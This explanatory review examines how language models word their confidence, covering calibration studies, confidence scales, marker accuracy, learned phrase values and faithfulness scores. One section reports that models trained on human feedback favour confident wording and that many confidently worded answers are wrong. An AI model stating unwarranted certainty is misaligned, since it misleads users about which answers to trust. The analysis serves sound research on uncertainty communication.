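Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same four base models. Their main prompt listed ten phrases, each with a numeric range, such as "Likely" (0.6–0.7) and "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), and told the model to write only the phrase. Because the prompt defined the phrases and the model gave no separate number, this format cannot show whether a model's own words and numbers agree.

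One further version asked for a phrase without ranges, and another asked for a probability without phrases. The table gives TriviaQA results for three pairs of models, with ECE first and AUROC second.

| Model | Phrase with range | Phrase only | Number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.129 / 0.769 | 0.099 / 0.756 | 0.195 / 0.735 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 0.042 / 0.782 | 0.059 / 0.762 | 0.184 / 0.806 |
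| GLM-4 | 0.084 / 0.675 | 0.077 / 0.713 | 0.103 / 0.782 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 0.029 / 0.777 | 0.080 / 0.777 | 0.080 / 0.832 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 0.130 / 0.749 | 0.116 / 0.760 | 0.163 / 0.688 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 0.104 / 0.763 | 0.108 / 0.805 | 0.133 / 0.841 |

The reasoning models usually did better in all three formats. With the main prompt, the reasoning model was better on every measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set, by Yoon and colleagues' count. Their appendix shows one more exception, R1-Distill-Qwen, which had a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart on one set of mathematics questions (0.105 against 0.094). Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, also have identical results to the last digit throughout the main experiment, probably because of a copying error, so the table above leaves both out. Neither problem changes the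 general pattern.

Yoon and colleagues describe the number-only format as worse for calibration, and on TriviaQA no model in their table had a lower ECE with a bare number than with a phrase. But all three reasoning models had their highest AUROC with numbers, both on TriviaQA and on NonambigQA, a second set of factual questions. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA was three times as high with numbers as with phrases, probably because its numbers were too high overall, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better.

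### Changing the scale changes the number

In most experiments, researchers ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 and treat the reply as a measurement of confidence. Dai and Wang tested whether the scale affects the result, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on knowledge, mathematics and misconception questions. On every scale, the prompt defined the lowest value as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty.

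On a scale from 60 to 100, a model with 50% confidence should write 80. The models' replies clustered near the top of this scale. If the models had adapted to it, their replies would have covered the same share of the range as on the 0–100 scale. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies covered 7.8% of the 0–100 scale but only 3.1% of the 60–100 scale, which is little more than one point. A reply of 95 means 95% confidence on the 0–100 scale but 87.5% on the 60–100 scale, because it lies 35 points up a 40-point range.

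Models still favored round numbers when the scale had an unusual range. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of each model's replies were multiples of five, although these make up only 15 of the 74 permitted values. On a scale from 3 to 38, some models often gave numbers outside the range. About 21% of Qwen3-30B's replies were clearly outside it.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which lowered the ECE of all six models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, most of the apparent improvement in calibration may come from how the answers were grouped to calculate ECE. GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 when the groups covered equal widths of the scale, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when each group had the same number of answers. Llama-4-Maverick shows the same pattern.

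The 0–20 scale also did better by 0.03 to 0.08 on the preprint's main measure, which is ideally 1 and shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. But some of the preprint's figures do not match. GPT-5.2's accuracy is 0.81 in the summary but averages 0.79 over the three question sets, so a difference of 0.03 deserves caution. It is clearer that a stated number can change when only the scale has changed. Experimenters should therefore try at least two scales before attributing a gap to the difference between words and numbers.

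### Eight numbers for 872 reviews

Stated numbers are also sparse, meaning that a model uses only a few of the values available. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 film reviews as positive or negative and to give a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its replies gave a confidence of 95. Across four classification tasks, the five most common values accounted for 92% of Qwen3-32B's replies and 96% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Turning on reasoning reduced these shares only to 89% and 90%.

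Dai and Wang found the same tendency in newer models. Each model they tested used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible confidence values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right.

Gaps between the stated confidence numbers make it hard to choose a cut-off for doubtful answers. In the film reviews, setting aside the 205 least confident labels left an accuracy of 97.9% on the remaining labels. The next possible cut-off set aside 345 labels and left an accuracy of 98.7%.

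Merdjanovska and colleagues used the token probabilities of the two digits to distinguish confidence levels more finely. Suppose a model writes 95 after giving the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8. The expected first digit is 8.7, and if the second digit is certain to be 5, the result is 92 instead of 95. On the film reviews, this method produced 630 different values. However, the method requires access to token probabilities, and its result is not the number a user would see.

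Models use only a few different numbers to state their confidence, which limits any comparison with words. A number such as 95 works much like a word, as a single label for answers that may differ considerably in how sure the model is. If the model's words do distinguish between those answers, they will seem to disagree with the number. A word's value can also fall between the numbers a model uses. Qwen3-32B never used 80 in the film reviews, so a word equivalent to 80 would have been at least 5 points from every number it wrote.

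Sparsity can equally create agreement where no relationship exists. Take a model that writes 95 for 80% of its answers and 65 for the rest. In another conversation, it calls 80% of the answers "almost certain" and the rest "likely", and suppose these words are worth 95 and 65. If the words and numbers are completely unrelated, they will still match on 68% of answers:

(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

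The remaining 32% differ by 30 points each, so the average gap is only 9.6 points. The number doesn't help predict which word the model will choose, but a gap this small could make the two look reasonably consistent. A fair test has to compare the observed gap with the gap after shuffling the words among the answers.

### Measuring the disagreement on each answer

A direct measure of consistency starts with one subtraction per answer:

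gap = stated number − the model's own number for the word it used

Suppose a model assigns 95% to "almost certain", 75% to "likely" and 50% to "possible". The invented responses below come from separate conversations in which the answer is held fixed.

| Answer | Word used | Word's value | Stated number | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | likely | 75 | 90 | +15 |
| B | almost certain | 95 | 85 | −10 |
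| C | likely | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| D | possible | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| E | almost certain | 95 | 85 | −10 |

The gaps sum to zero, so their signed average is 0. Ignoring signs, they sum to 70, so the unsigned average is 14 points. The signed average measures whether the numbers are generally higher than the words, and here they are not. The unsigned average measures how far apart the two reports typically are. If every gap had been +14, both averages would be 14, and subtracting 14 from each stated number would make the reports identical. For the five answers in the table, no single amount subtracted from every number would do this.

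Part of the average gap between a model's words and numbers can arise because the model doesn't always give a word the same value. Petridis and colleagues found round-trip errors from about 4 to 28 points, which show how much translating between words and numbers can contribute on its own. The experimenter should therefore ask for each word's value several times, in conversations that contain no question or answer. Asking for the stated number twice gives a second baseline. If a model's numbers differ by 12 points between attempts, they can't be expected to match its words much more closely than that.

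Lin and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and Yoon and colleagues all collected words and numbers on the same questions, but they report the quality of each format separately, without measuring the gap between the word and the number for each answer. Their results can show that the two formats are about equally well calibrated, but the formats could still disagree widely on individual answers.

A simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows how large those disagreements can be. Each of 100,000 simulated questions had a random chance of a correct answer, spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One method of estimating confidence always reported 50%, and another reported the true chance for each question. Their ECEs were 0.00 and 0.01. Yet the two reports would differ by 25 points on average, because that is the average distance between 50% and the true chance.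 If the first method were a model's words and the second its numbers, their ECEs would be practically equal despite this difference.

Xia and colleagues propose measuring the robustness of confidence estimates. They hold an answer fixed, ask for confidence through several prompts with the same meaning, and calculate how much the values vary. In their tests on nine models, methods with good calibration often failed this check. The same calculation would work if one prompt asked for a word and another for a number.

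## How often answers marked "likely" are correct

Marker accuracy is the share of answers with a given marker, such as "likely", that are correct. It directly measures what someone who sees "likely" beside an answer mostly wants to know.

To measure how often answers with a given marker, such as "likely", are correct, Liu and colleagues gave a model questions with known answers and told it to write its answer first and then one marker. The model then extracted the marker from each reply, and GPT-4o-mini extracted it when the model failed.

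Each marker accuracy applies to one model, one marker and one set of questions. The marker can't influence the answer because the answer comes first in the reply.

### How many answers a reliable figure needs

When only a few answers are marked "likely", the share that are right is a poor estimate of the underlying rate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to show this uncertainty, gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with the count. It works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. If 7 of 10 answers marked "likely" are right, the interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. If 70 of 100 are right, it runs from about 0.60 to 0.78. Ten answers are therefore too few to tell whether answers marked "likely" are right about 40% of the time or almost 90% of the time.

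Comparing two words takes even more data. If answers marked "likely" were correct 70% of the time and answers marked "probably" 60%, the model would have to use each word about 170 times for that difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level.

Liu and colleagues excluded markers with fewer than ten uses from most of their analyses. They give confidence intervals of about 23% for ten uses, 10% for 50 and 5% for 200, apparently as plus-or-minus figures. They also repeated the analyses with minimums of 50 and 100 uses. The intervals cover only random variation from sampling similar questions, so they don't show how a marker will perform on a different subject.

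### Errors in confidently worded answers

Grouping many markers into a few broad classes avoids small counts. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude 2. They used 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. They classed 76 expressions in the replies as certain, such as "I'm confident", and 105 as uncertain, such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

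Answers with an expression of certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers with an expression of uncertainty 32%. Guessing would have scored 25%. The wording therefore gave some information about accuracy, but almost half of the confident answers were wrong. The models expressed certainty in 20% of replies and uncertainty in 14%. They rarely expressed either unless a prompt asked them to or told them to reason step by step.

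Zhou and colleagues trace this preference to training on human feedback. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, the base models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the models trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often. An open reward model, which scores replies during such training, gave plain answers an average of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human preference data behind it showed a much smaller bias against uncertainty, which was expressed in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones.

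*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) later found a similar gap when nobody asked the models to hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, because hedges were rare. Only 24.7% of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the right ones had one. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, neither has a hedge in about two thirds of the pairs, so the wording gives no clue which is wrong. A reader who double-checked only the hedged answers would have missed three quarters of the errors.

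*Wrong with Confidence* included some questions that left out information needed to answer them, such as which person or place they were about. A model has to guess the missing information to answer such a question, and 52.0% of these answers were wrong. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of the wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The model first named its assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 answers.

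Hedged answers are less accurate on average in these results. Because the results pool the hedging words together, they don't show whether "likely" and "almost certain" each have a stable accuracy.

### Marker accuracy within and across datasets

Liu and colleagues tested individual markers on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The seven datasets covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, medicine, law and, in MMLU, a mix of exam subjects.

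For each model and dataset, the researchers calculated how often answers with each marker were correct on a training set of questions, which gave a table with entries such as 85% for "almost certain" and 70% for "likely". They then collected answers to separate test questions, gave each answer the percentage for its marker and computed the expected calibration error (ECE). In the within-dataset test, the table and the test questions came from the same dataset. In the cross-dataset test, the table came from another dataset, and the result is an average over all 42 such combinations. For comparison, they asked each model for a confidence from 0 to 100 and computed the ECE of those numbers.

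The last column below measures how consistently the markers rank by accuracy across datasets. If answers marked "almost certain" are correct more often than those marked "likely" on medical questions, the same should be true on legal questions. Liu and colleagues ranked the markers by accuracy in each dataset and calculated the rank correlation for each pair of datasets.

| Model | ECE within dataset (%) | ECE across datasets (%) | ECE of stated numbers (%) | Rank correlation |
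|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.09 | 15.95 | 22.70 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.58 | 24.81 | 24.46 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.85 | 23.60 | 21.84 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.66 | 20.38 | 17.98 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.78 | 10.40 | 8.86 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.65 | 17.15 | 12.79 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 8.55 | 11.84 | 7.56 | 0.28 |
| Average | 8.17 | 17.73 | 16.60 | 0.21 |

Within a dataset, the markers seem to do twice as well as the stated numbers, but they had an advantage. Liu and colleagues fitted the marker table to past right and wrong answers, as Tian and colleagues did with their phrase values, but used the stated numbers raw. They could have fitted the numbers too, for instance by replacing every "95" with the share of training answers marked 95 that were correct. Even without this fitting, GPT-4o's stated numbers had a lower error than its markers, although Liu and colleagues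 write that the markers' within-dataset error is consistently lower.

The low ECE also doesn't show that the markers separate right answers from wrong ones. Ignoring the markers and assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy on the training questions might have produced an ECE below 8.17%. Liu and colleagues report neither that baseline nor an AUROC for the markers.

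The cross-dataset test is fairer because it tests the table on a different dataset from the one used to build it. The markers lose their advantage here and do worse than the stated numbers for six of the seven models. The difference is small for some models, including Mistral-7B (24.81% against 24.46%).

### Why the table changes

If "likely" had a fixed meaning for a model, answers marked "likely" would be correct just as often on harder questions, and the model would use the word less. For example, a model might use two markers, "almost certain" (right 90% of the time) and "possible" (right 50% of the time). On an easy dataset, it marks 75 of 100 answers "almost certain" and 25 "possible", and gets 80 right. On a hard one, it marks 25 "almost certain" and 75 "possible", and gets 60 right. Its overall accuracy falls by 20 points, but the accuracy for each marker stays the same.

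Liu and colleagues found that a marker's accuracy tended to be lower when the questions were harder. For each marker, they correlated its accuracy in the seven datasets with the model's overall accuracy in those datasets. If markers had fixed meanings, the two would not be systematically related, but the average correlation was 0.76. Some of this correlation is automatic, because overall accuracy is an average of the marker accuracies, and a marker that appears in most answers will follow it closely whatever the model does. That can't easily explain a high correlation for the rarer markers.

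Liu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy varies, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If "likely" is right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in three datasets, the mean is 70, the standard deviation is about 8 and the coefficient is about 12%. They calculated it for one marker across datasets and for all the markers within one dataset. In a useful vocabulary, the coefficient would be low across datasets, because each word's accuracy stays about the same, and high within each dataset, because different words signal different chances of being right.

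| Minimum uses per marker | Same marker, different datasets | Different markers, same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.4% | 19.8% |
| 50 | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 23.9% | 12.2% |

Among markers used at least 100 times, the accuracy of a single word varied about twice as much between datasets as accuracy varied between words within a dataset. Knowing the subject of a question would therefore usually help more than knowing the marker in predicting whether one of these models is right. The drop in the last column suggests that much of the apparent difference between rare markers was noise, though a higher minimum number of uses could also remove rare words that do signal strong doubt.

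Noise doesn't explain the weak agreement in ranking either. Raising the minimum number of uses barely changed the average rank correlation, which was 0.21 with a minimum of ten, 0.23 with 50 and 0.21 with 100. The order may be easier to preserve within one subject. When Liu and colleagues compared an easy and a hard set of mathematics questions, the rank correlation was 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for Mistral-7B. They present these values as low, but each is more than twice that model's average across the seven datasets.

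Their conclusion that question diversity explains the differences in within-dataset error needs more caution. They base it on StrategyQA (14.42%) and MMLU (15.97%), which cover many subjects and had higher errors than the mathematics, medical and law sets (6.25% to 9.53%). But StrategyQA has only 229 test questions. If these were spread evenly over 20 markers, each marker would have about 11 answers, and luck alone would produce an average gap of around 11 points. The averages also imply that BoolQ and CSQA, the general-knowledge and common-sense sets missing from that comparison, had errors of only about 2%, which is hard to reconcile with diversity as the main cause.

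Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure that only 4 of the 49 model-dataset combinations include a marker with an accuracy below 10%. But three of the seven datasets consist of yes/no questions, where a model that expects its answer to be wrong 90% of the time should give the other answer. It would be strange to want markers with very low accuracy on those datasets.

More accurate models had steadier markers. Across the seven models, average accuracy had a correlation of −0.88 with how much a marker varied between datasets and 0.75 with the agreement in ranking. Seven models is a small sample, and the first correlation arises partly because variation is measured relative to the mean. A 10-point swing is 20% of a mean of 50 but only 12.5% of a mean of 80, so a model that is right more often gets a lower coefficient of variation for the same swing.

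### Learning a number for each phrase

Marker accuracy has no rule for replies that contain several markers. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's answer to a question about how to bring on a sneeze contained both "not completely confident" and "I think". Liu and colleagues avoided such cases by allowing one marker per answer. VOCAL, which Duan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, learns a value between 0 and 1 for every phrase and averages the values of the phrases in a reply to get the reply's confidence.

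VOCAL chooses the values that best predict which answers are right. For one answer with average value *c*, where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

loss = −*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*)

An answer with a value of 0.8 costs 0.22 if it is right and 1.61 if it is wrong, so the method penalizes confident errors heavily. If every reply had exactly one phrase, the result would simply be marker accuracy. For a phrase that appears in *n* answers, *k* of them right, the total loss is

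−*k* log *c* − (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *c*)

and it is lowest where *k*/*c* = (*n* − *k*)/(1 − *c*), which gives *c* = *k*/*n*.

Rare phrases would still get unreliable values, so VOCAL adds a penalty when similar phrases have different values:

penalty = γ × sum of *W* × (difference between the two values)²

The sum runs over pairs of phrases, *W* is their similarity and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Duan and colleagues say the aim is to give similar values to phrases with similar meanings, but by default they measure similarity by shared three-part sequences, which for single words must be sequences of three letters. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six different sequences, for a similarity of 0.67, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty therefore pulls the value for "likely" toward the value for "unlikely" but does not link it to the value for "probable". The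 default γ is small (0.005), so this should matter mainly for phrases with few answers, which the penalty is meant to help.

Duan and colleagues compared the learned values with a table of how people interpret 115 phrases, which they built from earlier studies with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, the human table separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the table's AUROC was 0.41 and VOCAL's was about 0.6.

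An AUROC below 0.5 means that the answers people would read as more confident were more often wrong. Reversing the human order would have given 1 − 0.41 = 0.59, so the learned table did hardly better than the reversed human table. This supports the claim that human readings can mislead, at least for this model and dataset, but an AUROC of 0.6 is still a weak signal.

VOCAL did better elsewhere, reaching an AUROC of 0.700 for GPT-4o on SciQ and 0.715 for DeepSeek-V3.1 on GSM-Hard, a harder set of mathematics problems. In five of six tests, it beat two scores based on the token probabilities of a single answer. As with Liu and colleagues' markers, the comparison is uneven, because VOCAL learned from 300 questions with known answers per dataset and the other scores did not. In one test, its AUROC rose from about 0.52 with 100 training examples to 0.60 with 500.

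Values learned from one model often worked for another. Duan and colleagues trained VOCAL on one model's SciQ answers and applied it to another's, and the AUROC stayed between 0.60 and 0.72. They conclude that models share much of their usage. However, every model answered questions from the same dataset, so the test didn't measure the change between tasks that Liu and colleagues found.

### What the learned values mean

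Some of the learned values are far below the probabilities people assign to the same phrases. Duan and colleagues report learned values on SciQ of 0.355 for GPT-4o's "very likely" and 0.000 for its "likely", while people read these phrases as 0.853 and 0.655. The table below adds values that VOCAL learned for GPT-3.5-Turbo on SciQ and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A dash means the phrase is not in the source table.

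| Phrase | People | GPT-4o, SciQ | GPT-3.5, SciQ | GPT-3.5, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretty sure | – | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 | 0.880 | – |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 | 0.720 | 0.908 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 | – | – |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 | – | 0.997 |
| not completely confident | – | – | 0.760 | 0.003 |

The values VOCAL learns are weights in an average and can differ greatly from accuracy rates, so GPT-4o's value for "likely" does not show that it was wrong every time it wrote the word. Suppose answers with "sure" alone are right 90% of the time, and answers with both "sure" and "likely" are right 45% of the time. To match the second rate, the two words' values must average 0.45. If "sure" is worth 0.90, "likely" must be worth 0, even though almost half of the answers that contain it are right.

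Small samples could produce the same extremes. A phrase that appears in only one training answer gets a value near 0 or 1, depending on whether that answer was right, unless the penalty pulls it back. Duan and colleagues don't report how often each phrase was used, so the 0.000 for "likely" could come from two answers or fifty. In the MedQA table, 34 of the 40 phrases have values below 0.04 or above 0.99. "Highly probable" gets 1.000 and "highly likely" gets 0.008, a gap that no plausible difference in usage could explain.

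On SciQ, all 23 values for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31 (0.355 is 11/31, 0.677 is 21/31 and 0.839 is 26/31), and all the values for GPT-3.5-Turbo are multiples of 1/25. Accuracy rates calculated separately for each phrase would be unlikely to share a denominator, because each phrase appears in a different number of answers.

This pattern would appear if someone rounded the original values to two decimals and then stretched them so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. A set that originally covered 0.31 of the scale would then fall in steps of 1/31. "Likely" would be at 0.000 only because it had the lowest value in the table, and "very likely" would originally have been 0.11 above it and 0.10 below "almost certain". Duan and colleagues mention this kind of stretching for their ECE calculation but not for the phrase tables, so this explanation is a guess. If it is correct, comparing the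 stretched values with human readings on the same scale makes the differences look far larger than they are.

Eight of GPT-4o's phrases also share the value 0.355. They include "very likely", but also "because", "can" and "closely tied", which hardly express uncertainty. The shared value more likely results from the method having little evidence about these phrases than from all eight being equally reliable. The prompt may also have contributed, since it listed human uncertainty phrases and told the model to use such expressions in its answer. The model may therefore have inserted "very likely" just to include a phrase, whatever its confidence.

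So the table is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title that "very likely" means "uncertain". The AUROC results are stronger evidence, because Duan and colleagues calculated them on separate questions and because stretching a whole table would not change the order of the answers.

### Can a model use words in its own way?

Liu and colleagues defend marker accuracy by arguing that a model may use words in its own way if it does so consistently. They point out that people also interpret these words differently, so there is no single human scale for a model to match. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* gives the example "I believe the answer is apple", which a reader could reasonably take as 30% or 70%. On this view, someone could work out how often a model's answers marked with each word are correct and translate the words for readers.

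The argument is sound but incomplete. A company that uses one model to answer one kind of question could keep a record and tell its customers that "answers worded like this were right 62% of the time". Customers would not need to know what "likely" means to the model, because the word would be a label, much like "john" and "sam" in Lin and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3. But steadiness alone isn't enough, because a model that wrote "likely" beside every answer would be perfectly steady, and the word would not help customers decide which answers to check.

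Ordinary readers have no such record, so they act on the usual sense of the words. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on confident openings about 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. They treated plain statements almost like confident ones. The exact wording mattered a great deal, with 68% relying on "It is likely it's" and only 24% on "It is probable it's", although the human table of Duan and colleagues gives the two words nearly the same value.

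People can adjust to a model's usage if they learn after every question whether the answer was right. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave new participants 50 questions with this feedback. When confident answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong, participants chose correctly 97% of the time and used the wording almost perfectly after about 20 questions. In another version, five of the first 20 questions had confident but wrong answers. Participants chose correctly on 76% of those 20 questions and on 86% of the remaining 30, where the wording was reliable again.

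These figures probably overstate how well people do, because Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude those who weren't trying. The task was also easier than learning how a particular model uses these words, since participants only had to trust confident words and distrust hedges, as they would with a person. Learning that a model's "very likely" signals more doubt than its "I think" would mean overriding that habit, and most users never find out whether each answer was right.

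A developer could solve this problem by publishing the table. The change between tasks is harder to fix because each kind of question would need its own table. A user who asks about a drug, a contract and a sum in one conversation may see "likely" three times, with a different accuracy each time. Software that translated the word would have to identify the type of question and have enough past answers of that type with known results.

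Correctness may be the wrong standard for judging whether a model uses these words consistently in its own way, since a model can be consistently confident in something false. When Liu and Cohan instead judged markers by "marker internal confidence", the average agreement among sampled answers for each marker, the values again transferred less well to other datasets than to new questions from the same dataset.

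## Whether hedged wording tracks how much a model's answers vary

Researchers can compare a model's wording with its own uncertainty, without knowing which answers are right, by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how often its answers agree. If a model gives the same answer to one question every time but alternates between two answers to another, it should word its answer to the first question more firmly.

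### From repeated answers to a score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the faithfulness score that the later studies below adapt. They drew *k* = 20 further answers to each question and calculated, for a claim *A* in the model's original answer,

sampling agreement = 1 − (number of answers that contradict *A*) / *k*

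A second language model identified the contradictions and estimated each claim's decisiveness. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and sampling agreement across the response's claims.

Suppose a model answers "It is likely the Loire", and when it is sampled 20 more times, 11 answers name the Loire and 9 name the Rhône. The sampling agreement is 1 − 9/20 = 0.55. If readers take "likely" to mean 0.70, the answer's decisiveness is 0.15 higher than the agreement, so its faithfulness is 0.85. A flat "It is the Loire", with a decisiveness of 1, would score 0.55. If all 20 further answers had named the Loire, the flat answer would score 1 and the hedged one 0.70, so the measure penalizes unnecessary hedges as well as missing ones.

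Two answers can differ without contradicting each other. A model that says Barack Obama was born in "Hawaii" on some attempts and "Honolulu, Hawaii" on others has a sampling agreement of 1. Related methods, such as semantic entropy, can count these as different answers because the first doesn't imply the second.

Because the score averages over claims, a model can raise it by adding obvious ones. If the flat answer about the Loire also included the claim that the river is in France, which no sample contradicts, its faithfulness would rise from 0.55 to 0.775. Yona and colleagues avoided this by using questions with short answers that usually contain one claim.

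Twenty samples also give only a rough estimate of how often a model repeats an answer. If it would repeat an answer 70% of the time in the long run, the agreement measured from 20 samples is off by about 8 points on average, so even perfectly faithful wording would score about 0.92 on that answer.

### Flat answers unless asked to hedge

Yona and colleagues tested Gemini Nano, Pro and Ultra, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of 932 questions. PopQA asks about films, books and people, many of them obscure, and Natural Questions consists of real user queries. They removed ambiguous questions so that varying answers would reflect gaps in the model's knowledge rather than different readings of the question.

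With a plain prompt, the models hedged none of their answers, even though the highest average agreement between sampled answers on PopQA was about 0.8. They scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to give a less specific answer when unsure made no real difference to the scores (0.51 to 0.54).

Asking models to hedge when uncertain had mixed results. Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA rose from 0.54 to 0.70, the highest in the study, while Gemini Nano's stayed at about 0.5. Adding four worked examples of good hedging raised GPT-4's score on the same questions from 0.58 to 0.63, but Gemini Ultra's fell back to 0.53.

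Asking a model to hedge can also change its answer. In one example, the plain prompt produced the unhedged claim that Harold Pinter wrote the screenplay for *The Dress*, while the hedging prompt with examples produced "probably Alex van Warmerdam". The models also declined to answer about 10% of questions when asked to hedge, compared with 1% under the plain prompt. The score leaves these questions out, so a model gets no credit for writing "I don't know", even when that is the most faithful reply.

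### What a score of 0.7 is worth

To compute these scores, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bands of sampling agreement, average the faithfulness within each band and then average the ten results. They call this measure conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. Each band counts equally, however many answers it holds. A plain average over all answers would give a high score to a model that is usually sure and never hedges. For example, if its sampling agreement averaged 0.8, its unhedged answers would score 0.8.

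They describe 0.5 as the baseline that a model earns if its wording has nothing to do with its confidence. That is true of a model that never hedges. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its faithfulness equals its sampling agreement *c*, and the average of *c* over all levels from 0 to 1 is 0.5. But other fixed wordings earn more. If a model always writes with decisiveness *d*, its average gap is

½*d*² + ½(1 − *d*)²

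because the levels below *d* contribute the first term and the levels above it the second. Subtracting this from 1 gives

cMFG = 0.5 + *d*(1 − *d*)

The score is highest at *d* = 0.5, where it reaches 0.75. The table applies the formula to some fixed wordings, using the values that surveyed readers typically give them.

| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 1.0 | 0.50 |
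| "Highly likely" | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| "Likely" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "About even" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model that called every answer "likely" would score slightly higher than Gemini Ultra's best result, even though its wording would give users no information about which answers to doubt.

Yona and colleagues also give 0.5 as the score for wording whose decisiveness is random. This holds if the model picks at random between the two extremes, 0 and 1. If its decisiveness is spread evenly over the whole scale, the average distance between two unrelated numbers is one third, so the score is 0.67.

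If a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence, its score is 0.5 plus the average of *d*(1 − *d*), where *d* is the confidence the wording conveys. A model that stated a random half of its answers flatly and worded the other half at 0.5 would score 0.5 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.625. GPT-4's best score was 0.63. A rise from 0.5 to 0.63 may therefore show only that the model hedged more, not that it hedged the answers it was less confident in.

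The score should therefore be reported with the correlation between decisiveness and sampling agreement. This correlation shows whether firmer wording goes with higher agreement, and fixed or random wording can't produce it except by chance. It doesn't detect wording that is too firm by a constant amount, but the average gap between decisiveness and agreement does. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against agreement for two of their best combinations of model and prompt, and they describe the correlation as weak. Those plots are better evidence of poor faithfulness than a score close to 0.5.

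Liu and Cohan also write, in a 2026 paper, that decisiveness unrelated to confidence scores 0.5, and Yona and colleagues interpret a cMFG of 0.5 the same way in their 2026 paper on hallucinations. Neither statement accounts for a model that always hedges to the same moderate degree.

### Sixteen more models

*MetaFaith*, known mainly for a prompting method, also reports a much larger evaluation of 16 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, which range from obscure facts to mathematics. The researchers used a plain prompt and four short requests to express uncertainty.

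With the plain prompt, the models' average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best prompt for each dataset, it was between 0.50 and 0.62. The second range is biased upward because the researchers chose each prompt after seeing its score. Even so, the highest score for any model on any dataset was 0.72, below the 0.75 a model would get by wording every answer at 0.5.

Some of the low scores look like a problem with the measure. If every answer contains one claim and all ten bands contain answers, even the worst possible wording would score at least 0.20 overall, because decisiveness in the middle bands can't differ from agreement by much more than 0.5. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini both scored 0.00 with the plain prompt on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements in text, and OLMo2-7B scored 0.08 on a set of mathematics problems. Some bands were probably empty in these cases,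 and an average over the remaining bands is hard to compare with one over all ten.

The method of collecting repeated answers also differed. According to *MetaFaith*, the answers came from beam search, which looks for the most probable sequences of tokens instead of drawing answers at random. The 20 answers could therefore include a wrong one that the model would rarely give, and it would count as much as a common one. This means the measured agreement only approximates the chance that the model would repeat its answer.

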